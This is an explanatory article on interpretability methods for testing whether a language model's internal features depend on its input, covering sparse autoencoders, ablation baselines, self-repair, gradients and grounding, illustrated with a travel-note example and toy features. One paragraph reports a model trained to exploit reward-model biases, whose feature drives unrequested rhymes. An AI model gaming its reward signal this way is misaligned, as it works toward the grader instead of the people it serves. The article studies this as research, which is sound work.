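# Measuring whether a model's internal features depend on its input

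## What does it mean for a feature to depend on its input?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a passage of text or a photograph, into an output. Some of these numbers, or combinations of them, track properties that a person can name, such as whether the text mentions Paris or the photograph shows a dog. Researchers call such a number or combination a feature. A feature may have a high value because of something specific in the input or because its value is high on almost any input, and a single run of the network is not enough to tell which.

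Research on hallucination has drawn attention to whether features depend on their input. *From Noise to Narrative* (Suresh, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) linked hallucinated output to "input-insensitive" features, which change little or not at all when the input changes. Checking that link requires a definition of dependence. There are several, and the same feature can depend on its input under one definition but not under another.

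### From a travel note to a feature

Suppose someone pastes a note into a chatbot, "Marta lands in Paris on Friday. She has booked two nights in Paris," and asks where Marta is staying. The language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Layers then rewrite these lists one after another. Attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position with collections of neurons. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It builds its answer one token at a time.

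An activation is the numerical value of a neuron, a feature or some other part of a layer on a given input. Single neurons are poor units of study because most of them respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of many activations.

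The common tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If $h$ is the list of activations at one token position, the SAE computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most of the $a_i$ at zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ towards $h$. Suresh and colleagues also penalise the sum of the $a_i$, which keeps the number of active features small. Their image model has 768 activations per position, and their dictionary for it has 49,152 features.

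The dictionary comes without labels, so people or other language models write them by reading the texts on which a feature activates most strongly. *Position* (2025), a paper on the proper uses of SAEs, therefore distinguishes a feature, which is a number inside the network, from a concept, which is a quality that an input may or may not have. A label such as "mentions Paris" is a guess that the feature corresponds to the concept. There is reason to be cautious about such guesses. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted known features in artificial data and found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, though they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

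### Knowledge in the weights, and two meanings of hallucination

If both mentions of Paris are deleted from Marta's note, the chatbot may still answer "Paris", since so much travel writing is about that city. That answer would come from parametric knowledge, which is what a model can say from its trained weights without reading it in the input. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which the user or a search system supplies along with the question. Models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. Unexpectedly, Augenstein's group found that altered passages sway models more on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly.

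Hallucination has two meanings, and neither fits this contrast well. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any statement that the document does not support, true or false. As chatbots spread, the word came to cover fluent statements that are false about the world. These two meanings can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that a fictional character has no real address. That reply would count as a hallucination in summarisation research but not in research on general question answering. In a simpler example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the passage dates Google's founding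 to 2001, and the model contradicts it with the correct year, 1998.

Liu and colleagues would have every evaluation state which "world" it checks claims against and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Others prefer to use separate terms. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Augenstein and co-authors argued in 2024 that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas one can judge hallucination by comparing a response with the evidence the model was supposed to use. Under either approach, a claim about hallucination is incomplete unless it specifies the standard. Confabulation is a narrower term for when a model presents an output as a reading of evidence, or as the result of a computation, that did not produce it. A chatbot that says "According to your note, Marta is in Paris" when the user forgot to paste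 the note is confabulating, even if Marta is in Paris.

### Two links: input to feature, feature to output

Whether the input affects a feature and whether that feature affects the output are separate causal questions, and evidence about one does not answer the other.

Sometimes a feature depends on the input and also affects the output. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and answered "Austin". When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, features for California became active, so the state features depended on the city name. When they kept Dallas in the sentence but suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that the answer depended on the state features.

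The words that activate a feature can also differ from the words it promotes in the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that activates strongly on the word "primary". Boosting it moderately left no trace of the concept in the generated text, and boosting it hard produced the word "school" over and over. Boosting a feature from a later layer by the right amount produced fluent sentences about hair, although "hair" was not among the words that activated it. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features per layer on how well they reflected the words that activated them and how strongly they affected the output. Features in the first half of the network mostly reflected their activating words and had almost no measured effect on the output. The pattern reversed in the last third, and few features scored high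 on both measures.

Arad and colleagues define a feature's input score as the share of its top activating words that also appear among the words it promotes. A score of zero means only that the two lists do not overlap, so the hair feature may still respond to its input, for instance by activating on phrases after which "hair" is a likely next word.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, distinguish the part of the SAE that reads a feature from the part that writes it. A feature's encoder column reads from the layer and determines when the feature activates, and its decoder row writes back into the layer and determines what the activation does downstream. Their standard experiment sets one feature's activation, $z_i$, to zero and leaves everything else alone, which they write as $\mathrm{do}(z_i = 0)$. They point out that this tests only the writing side. A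 large change in the output after zeroing a feature is not evidence that the feature's value depended on the input.

A model's output can rely on activations that barely respond to the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, where a handful of activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141.0. Setting four of these activations to zero cut average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75% and left the model unable to predict ordinary text at all. Setting the same four to their average values instead gave an accuracy of 68.94%, so the model depends on these activations being present but hardly on their varying. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found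 that in Qwen3-4B, once the massive values have appeared, the activations at the first token point in nearly the same direction across inputs from different tasks. Qwen3-4B has no fixed start token that could explain this constancy.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes geometrically two ways a direction can fail to link input to output. It compares two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A *disconnected* direction takes different values on the two prompts, but no later part of the network uses it, so it cannot affect the output. A *dormant* direction could affect the output if its value were changed, but it takes the same value on both prompts.

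An experimenter can mistake a mixture of the two for a working feature. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures the change in output. Along a single direction $v$ of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

Now let $v = (v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})/\sqrt{2}$, and suppose that the two prompts differ by $\delta$ along the disconnected direction. Patching along $v$ then moves the activation by $\delta/2$ along each component. The disconnected component differs between the prompts, and the change along the dormant component affects the output, so $v$ appears to do both. In the unpatched network, the difference between the prompts does not reach the output this way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts one of the original results, from a task in which a model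 must pick the right name to finish a sentence. Patching an illusory direction in one MLP layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure.

### Three senses of dependence

To define a feature's dependence on its input more precisely, we can split the input into the part under study, $x_S$, and everything else, $x_R$, and write the feature's activation as $f(x_S, x_R)$. In Marta's note, $x_S$ might be the second mention of Paris.

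One sense of dependence is variation over a set of inputs. The simplest version is the variance of the feature over some collection $D$ of texts, $\mathrm{Var}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$. To tie it to the part under study, one holds the rest fixed, lets only $x_S$ vary, and averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_R)\big].$$

Variance needs a scale before it means much. The massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation hundreds of times that of a typical activation in the same layer, and Sun and colleagues call it nearly constant because 141 is small beside a mean of 2,557. Mutual information avoids the problem of units. It measures how much knowing the part $x_S$ reduces uncertainty about the feature:

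$$I(x_S; f) = H(f) - H(f \mid x_S),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For the whole input the quantity is of little use, since the input fixes the feature exactly and $I(x; f)$ reduces to $H(f)$. Any feature that varies at all then counts as dependent. For a part of the input it has more content, but it records association and not cause. Texts that mention Paris often mention France too, so a feature that reads only the word "France" still shares information with the word "Paris".

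Local sensitivity is about a single input. It is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x},$$

the rate at which the feature changes when one input number moves by a tiny amount and the others stay put. Words do not move by tiny amounts, so in language models the derivative is taken with respect to the numbers that encode a token. It describes the feature's behaviour right at the actual input and nowhere else. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, made the standard complaint, that a neuron can carry meaningful information at a point where its derivative is zero.

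The remaining sense is change under intervention. One replaces $x_S$ with something else, $x'_S$, keeps the rest, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_S f = f(x_S, x_R) - f(x'_S, x_R).$$

The result then depends on the choice of $x'_S$, which can be a baseline, meaning a reference value that stands for "absent", or a different meaningful value. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For images of white digits on black, they used an all-black image; for DNA sequences, they used average letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence. Marta's note has no obvious baseline. Deleting "Paris", replacing it with "the city" and replacing it with "Lyon" are three different interventions, and a feature may respond to one but not another.

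If a feature is constant over a set of inputs, swapping one of those inputs for another cannot change it. Beyond this, we can infer little about one kind of dependence from another. A feature can vary widely across a set of inputs but not respond to small changes around the input of interest. It can also share information with a word but stay the same when that word is replaced. Ablation, gradients, counterfactual swaps and Shapley values are four ways to quantify these definitions, and much of their disagreement comes from differences between the definitions.

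### Dependence on what?

We can say whether a feature depends on the input only after specifying which part of the input we mean. Lindsey and colleagues give an example from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. One of the model's features represents those biases. The team wrote 100 short questions and statements and laid them out as a chat between a human and an assistant. The feature was active on all 100, but on only one when the same texts appeared without the chat layout. It therefore depends heavily on the layout and hardly at all on which question or statement the chat contains. The feature also affects the output. The model often adds an unrequested rhyme after a poem, a habit that nobody trained into it directly, and suppressing the feature and some related ones cut the chance of such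 a rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

Even the massive activations depend partly on the input. Their size is nearly fixed, but in LLaMA2-7B two of the four appear on the first full stop or line break, so a text with neither has only two.

Some definitions of dependence specify a part of the input. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) defines the "grounding sensitivity" of a sentence in an answer, with respect to one unit of the supplied text, as the change in the model's predictions for that sentence when the unit is removed. The definition concerns outputs, but it also applies directly to features, and the unit can be an image, a passage, a question or a single word.

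### Why dependence is not yet grounding

Bouke treats sensitivity as a sign of dependence, but not as a definition of support. Removing a passage also shortens the text, shifts the position of later tokens and may break the formatting, and any of these can affect a model. An answer can also depend on text that is irrelevant to the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2024) on questions that models answer correctly without accompanying text. When a passage was placed before the question, the models stopped giving the known answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. For example, if placing a paragraph on medieval poetry before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight* changes the answer, the new answer depends on the paragraph even though nothing in the paragraph supports it.

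An answer can also depend on a relevant passage in the wrong direction. Marta's note could instead say, "Marta has cancelled Paris and will spend both nights in Lyon." If the chatbot answers "Paris" because the word appears in the note, replacing the word would change the answer. The answer therefore depends on the note, even though the note is evidence against Paris.

An output or a feature is *grounded* when the network produced it because of evidence in the input that supports it. The input must contain evidence for the claim, and that evidence must drive the result, rather than some accident of length or layout. Contrary evidence in the same place must also have lowered the feature or changed the answer. Bouke uses "grounding" more loosely, for any statement that the supplied evidence supports. This includes answers that match the evidence by coincidence. If a model answers "Paris" from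 parametric knowledge without using the note, the note supports the answer, but the answer is ungrounded in the stricter sense.

Grounding can also be partial. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway to "basketball" ran through features specific to Jordan, and another ran from the word "sport" to a general tendency to name some sport. Only the first pathway depends on the detail that makes the answer correct. Because an output can come from several pathways, a grounded feature does not guarantee a grounded output. The "mentions Paris" feature may accurately track Marta's note while the model's answer comes from a different pathway.

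### A toy example with three features

Real networks rarely come with a known right answer about what depends on what, so a small artificial case is useful for checking the measures. Take a passage that, like Marta's note, mentions a city twice. Let $x_1 = 1$ if the first mention says Paris and $x_1 = 0$ if it does not, and define $x_2$ in the same way for the second mention. Three features read this passage:

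$$A = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad B = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2, \qquad C = 1.$$

Feature A is active when the passage mentions Paris at least once. Feature B is active only when the passage mentions Paris exactly once. Feature C is active whatever the passage contains.

| First mention $x_1$ | Second mention $x_2$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
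| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The actual input is $(1,1)$, the note as Marta's friend pasted it. The baseline is $(0,0)$, the same note with a neutral phrase such as "the city" in both places. The formulas also accept values between 0 and 1, which no real mention takes but which are needed to take a derivative.

Feature A has the same form as a two-input network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to illustrate saturation, where a signal reaches its ceiling and further input adds nothing. It represents redundant evidence, which is common in real documents because important facts tend to appear more than once. In feature B, the effect of each mention depends on the other. Feature C is an idealised massive activation. Suppose someone had seen C active on a few passages about France and labelled it "Paris is mentioned". The label would look right on Marta's note, because A and C both equal 1 there,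 and they could discover the mistake only by comparing the note with other inputs.

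## What does removing part of the input, or a feature, show?

Ablation means replacing part of a network's input, or one of its features, with an uninformative stand-in and measuring what changes. Researchers use it to test whether a feature depends on the input and whether the output depends on the feature, but each test needs its own experiment.

To test whether the second mention of Paris in Marta's note drives the feature "mentions Paris", the experimenter runs the model on the original note and records the feature's activation. The experimenter then replaces that mention with a baseline, such as "the city", and runs the model again. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives the change under intervention, $\Delta_S f = f(x_S, x_R) - f(x'_S, x_R)$, where $x'_S$ is the baseline.

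To test whether the feature drives the answer, the experimenter leaves the note alone. The model runs as usual up to the layer that contains the feature. There the experimenter sets the feature's activation $a_i$ to a baseline $b_i$ and lets the later layers run on. The result is the change in an output score $y$:

$$\Delta_i y = y(x) - y\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_i = b_i)\big).$$

The usual score is a logit, the raw number a model assigns to a possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. For an SAE feature, the edit is $h' = h - (a_i - b_i)\,d_i$, which leaves the rest of the layer unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Either experiment can also remove several things at once. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines the joint version for internal components, which overwrites a set of them in the same run.

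### One mention or both

The toy features show why the choice between single and joint removal matters. The actual input is (1,1), where A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. The table gives the size of each feature's change.

| Removed from the note | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either mention alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both mentions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A stays at its maximum when one mention is removed, because the other is enough to keep it there, and falls to 0 only when both are removed. Feature B is inactive on the original note, becomes active when one mention is removed, and is inactive again when both are. Removing mentions one at a time therefore misses dependence on redundant evidence, while removing them together misses dependence in which their effects cancel. Only feature C gives zero in every row, and showing this required all the rows. A passage of 20 sentences has more than a million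 possible sets of sentences to remove, so in practice nobody tests them all.

A design that needs fewer runs presents each part alone. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, compares a model's answer from two inputs with its answers from each one alone. If each input alone reproduces the joint answer, either was enough; if neither does, the model needed both. Applied to the toy features, this rule correctly returns "either" for A and "both" for B. But it also returns "either" for C, which needs neither mention, so distinguishing A from C requires a run with both mentions removed.

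### What to put in the gap

A network always computes with some value, so an experimenter who removes part of the input or a feature has to put another value in its place. Choosing any of the common replacements means making an assumption about what counts as absence.

| Stand-in | What the experimenter does | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Cuts the words out | The shorter text differs only in the missing content |
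| Blank image | Supplies a uniform picture, or covers a region | The model handles blankness as absence, not as a picture of something |
| Blocked attention | Stops other positions from reading the chosen tokens | No other position already holds their information |
| Noise | Adds random numbers to an activation | The noise drowns out the original value |
| Zero | Sets the activation to 0 | Zero is a neutral value for later layers |
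| Average | Uses the mean activation over many inputs | The mean is neutral, even if no real input produces it |
| Resampling | Copies the activation from a random other input | The content of the other input does not matter |
| Best constant | Searches for the fixed value that does least damage | The inputs used in the search are the relevant ones |

Unlike deletion, blocking attention to some tokens keeps the text at its original length. However, the attention weights at each position add up to one, so the weight that the blocked tokens would have received goes to the remaining tokens. If attention is blocked only in the later layers, information from the blocked tokens may already have moved to other positions.

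Zero looks like the safest choice for an internal activation, but it can carry a strong message. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge statements true or false. They place every stand-in value $v$ on a scale set by a matched pair of statements, one true and one false:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}.$$

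Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the original statement and $a(x')$ is its activation on the partner. The original value gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0 and the partner's value gives −1. If a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives λ = −2, a stronger signal of "false" than the false statement produces. Replacing the activation with an average or a resampled value also gives different values of λ for different pairs, so the same type of ablation is a small intervention on one input and a large one on another.

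Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that a stand-in can do. *Deletion* removes information that the model needed. *Spoofing* inserts information that was never there, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives signals that contradict each other. Only deletion measures a component's importance. To keep spoofing small, they look for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to those of the intact model $M$:

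$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; L\big(M(X \mid \mathrm{do}(a_i = a)),\, M(X)\big).$$

$L$ measures the disagreement between two sets of predictions, and $D$ is a collection of inputs for one task. A constant contains no information about any particular input, so replacing a value with $a^*$ removes everything that value carried about the input. Zero, the average and a resampled value are also independent of the input, but none of them can do less damage than $a^*$, the least damaging constant. This includes the resampled value because its damage is the average over the constants it draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Any damage these replacements do beyond that of $a^*$ must be spoofing.

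Li and Janson found that this excess was large in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. By their argument, most of the damage that the older methods measured on this task came from the stand-in.

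The choice of stand-in also decides which question the experiment answers. If an output is $y = A \times C$ and the feature C is always 1, setting C to zero destroys the output, while replacing C with its best constant, 1, changes nothing. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B behaved the same way. Setting them to zero was ruinous, but setting them to their averages was harmless. Zeroing tests whether the network needs a feature to be present, whereas the best constant tests whether it needs the feature to vary. On the second test, a feature that never varies over $D$ always scores zero. A positive score therefore carries some information about both links, because it shows that the feature changes across the inputs in $D$ and that the output uses those changes. It does not identify which part of the input causes those changes.

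The score also depends on $D$. If every note in the collection mentions Paris, the best constant for feature A is 1 and the damage is zero, however strongly the answer relies on A. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the average, so they may miss a better one. They also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every available value might give the later layers some information.

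### Evidence in more than one place

Feature A's problem is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 420 questions about long documents and marked the places that independently establish each fact. In one benchmark, 19.5% of test questions had an exact copy of a required fact outside the location marked in the benchmark's official annotations, typically in a sentence restating a value from a chart.

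They then took questions that the models had answered correctly and whose input contained a copy of the fact. Masking only the annotated location left 76–94% of the answers correct across four models, while masking every known copy left 20–53% correct. In roughly half of these cases, an experimenter who masked only one location would have wrongly concluded that the answer did not depend on the fact. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model), but the drop was large in all four models.

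The natural remedy is to mask every copy, but this requires finding them all. Human reviewers found copies in 2 of 15 questions per benchmark that the original annotation had marked as having none. Automatic copy detection recovered 78% of the effect of masking the full annotated set. Masking everything that contained a key string worked as well, but covered three times the area. Yuan and colleagues point out that even with perfect masks, if two regions state the same fact, no combination of masking them can show which one the model read. According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), repeated text can also inflate scores, because it can be removed in several places and the measured effects can add up to more credit than the information deserves.

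The surrounding text may imply the missing part of an input even if it doesn't contain a literal copy, and this is also a form of redundancy. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) trained a small ten-layer model on intact number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then damaged some of the numbers. With 40% of the positions damaged, the model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time. When it succeeded, its activations at the last position pointed in nearly the same direction as on the undamaged sequence (cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions). When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer.

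Garg and Beck also copied activations from the undamaged run into the damaged one, position by position. In the first layer, this had about 20 times as much effect at damaged positions as at intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at the intact positions. A feature in a late layer may keep its value after a word is removed because earlier layers have already computed the same information from the other words. The result of a removal test can therefore depend on the layer where the feature is measured.

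The model's weights can also hold a copy of the information, and editing the input won't remove it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, found that removing single passages was a weak test of whether an answer came from the passages or from memory, with an AUC of 0.541–0.667 across six models.

### Inputs and activations unlike anything in training

A change after removal is also hard to interpret, because the model may be reacting to the damage to its input. Garg and Beck deleted words from prompts for five pretrained models, replaced words with function words such as "the", scrambled spellings, or inserted irrelevant sentences. A simple classifier reading the activations could tell damaged prompts from clean ones from the earliest layers on, with an AUC of about 0.96–1.00. Features can therefore track damage, and one that switches on when "Paris" is deleted may be responding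 to the broken sentence.

The drop in accuracy also depended on how the passage was damaged. Deletion and replacement caused the largest drop, misspelling a smaller one, and irrelevant sentences the smallest. A single figure for how much a model depends on a passage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of damage.

Internal ablations raise the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation can create a set of activations that no input could produce. Training gave the later layers no reason to respond sensibly to it. They particularly recommend against setting activations to zero. Kramár and colleagues use only values that a component takes on some other prompt, which rules out averages too. Swapping in a meaningful alternative goes further towards keeping the activations ones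 that a real input could produce.

These remedies make each value realistic but cannot guarantee a realistic combination. If one feature's value comes from a text about Lyon and all the others come from Marta's note about Paris, the later layers receive contradictory information. The best constant reduces the conflict because it is a compromise between many inputs, but it may be a value that no input produces.

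### Length, position and layout

Deletion changes the text's length and moves later tokens, so Bouke uses grounding sensitivity as a graded score, not as a test of exact independence. Some parts of a prompt also matter for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* notes that removing the question disrupts the output whatever the supporting text contains. Ranking parts of the prompt by the effect of removing them can therefore put the question first, even when the informative evidence is in a retrieved passage.

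One remedy is to replace text with filler of the same length, so that every other token keeps its place and the two runs can be compared position by position. Garg and Beck needed matching positions for their copying experiments on pretrained models, so there they replaced or misspelled words but did not delete any. They also left the answer choices and labels such as "Question" intact, and damaged only one marked region of the prompt. Another remedy is to remove an irrelevant passage of similar length from a similar place as a control, and to count only the difference between the two effects. Yuan and colleagues similarly checked that their results did not come merely from masking a larger area.

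Replacing part of the input with filler preserves length and position, but the filler has content of its own, which brings back the risk of spoofing. Deleting the part avoids adding content but shortens the input and shifts everything after the deletion. If a feature responds to both changes, the experimenter has better grounds for calling it dependent on the removed part than either test alone would give. If it responds to only one, the cause remains unclear.

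### Later layers that compensate

On the link from feature to output, the best-documented failure is self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a silenced one. Measuring it requires two versions of the ablation effect. The *total effect* lets later layers respond to the change, as in the formula for $\Delta_i y$ above. The *direct effect* holds every later component $m$ at the value it had in the original run:

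$$\Delta_i^{\text{direct}} y = y(x) - y\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_i = b_i,\; m = m(x))\big).$$

Self-repair is a component's direct effect on the output minus the total effect of silencing it, $\Delta_i^{\text{direct}} y - \Delta_i y$. If a component directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, but silencing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole layer with its output on other prompts and tracked the logit of the model's original top answer. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though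 breaking a layer should also harm the layers that use it. Another attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens with smaller parts and ordinary text. They silenced individual attention heads in several model families, using a million tokens of general training text for the smaller models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so silencing a head that had supported the right answer raised that answer's score. Because the effect varies so much, no fixed factor can correct for it.

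Part of it is arithmetic. Before computing logits, a model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Silencing a head usually shrinks the total from $S$ to a smaller $S'$, and division by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. When nothing else responds,

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

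where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's own contribution. With an original logit of 10, a lost contribution of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of only 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling has hidden more than a third of the loss. In Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, it made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head mattered most.

Another part comes from components that were already partly cancelling the silenced one. Suppose that one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one, in response, subtracts 0.7. Silencing the first also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Such cancellation is common in networks that haven't been altered. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels the previous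 layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer could write in the same direction as the removed output.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier researchers mistook standing opposition of this kind for repair. They varied a truth-tracking neuron's signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength, with no sign of a backup switching on at some threshold, and 52 of the 68 opposed the signal. This is good evidence against emergency backup on a true/false task read at a single token, but it does not yet explain the irregular repair that Rushing and Nanda saw across general text.

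Whatever its cause, compensation makes ablation scores hard to compare between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) silenced heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the prompt, in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They compared the models at the point where the silenced heads' direct contribution was 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model more than recovered this loss, ending about 0.05 logits above its starting point, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended about 0.38 logits below. Judged by the output alone, the heads would seem to matter only in the larger model.

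To measure the hidden contribution, researchers can hold later components at their original values. Gupta and colleagues did this for selected heads that responded to the damage, and found that these responses protected the answer at every model size. Freezing only the LayerNorm factor removes the arithmetic part. However, the direct effect omits everything a component does through later layers. In McGrath and colleagues' model, the early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A feature such as "mentions Paris" in an early layer could therefore be essential to the answer but have a direct effect close to zero. The total effect can also mislead, since it could be close to zero for a later feature that contributes heavily.

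## What do gradients show, and when do they mislead?

Ablation takes a separate run for every part removed, and Kramár and colleagues point out that Chinchilla 70B computes about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Gradients take much less computation. Software starts from a single number, such as a feature's activation or an output logit, and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers. One backward pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every earlier number in the network. Gradients are less accurate than ablation, however, because a derivative describes tiny changes around the actual input, while removing a word or switching off a feature is a large change.

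### The slope at the actual input

To find out which inputs drive a feature $f$, researchers multiply its derivative with respect to each input number $x_i$ by the distance from a baseline $x'_i$. The result is an estimated change:

$$G_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{x}.$$

With a baseline of zero, this is *gradient times input*. In a language model, a token's score is the sum of these products over its numbers.

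The estimate is exact when $f$ is linear, but none of the interesting toy features is. At (1,1), where Marta's note mentions Paris twice, the sum inside feature A is 2, well above the ceiling of 1. A tiny change in either mention therefore has no effect on A, and both gradients are 0. Feature B's derivative with respect to the first mention is $1 - 2x_2$, which is −1 at (1,1), and by symmetry the derivative for the second mention is also −1. Feature C has a gradient of 0 everywhere. These scores equal the results of removing one mention at a time, so they also fail to distinguish A from C. B's two scores add up to −2, although replacing both mentions leaves B unchanged.

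Saturation can also hide dependence on a single input. For example, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ rises from 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, to 0.993 at $x = 1$, where its slope, $5e^{-5x}$, is only 0.034. Gradient times input therefore gives 0.034 for an input that accounts for all of the 0.993. At the baseline the slope is 5, so an estimate using that slope would be about five times too large.

SAE features often have a gradient of zero, because a small change in any direction leaves an inactive feature inactive if it is well below its threshold. If a "mentions Paris" feature is inactive on a note about Lyon, its gradient doesn't show which word would have activated it.

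### Adding up slopes along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed measuring the slope all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves every input number along a straight line and accumulates the slopes:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

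The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The saturation example has only one input, so its score is the full 0.993.

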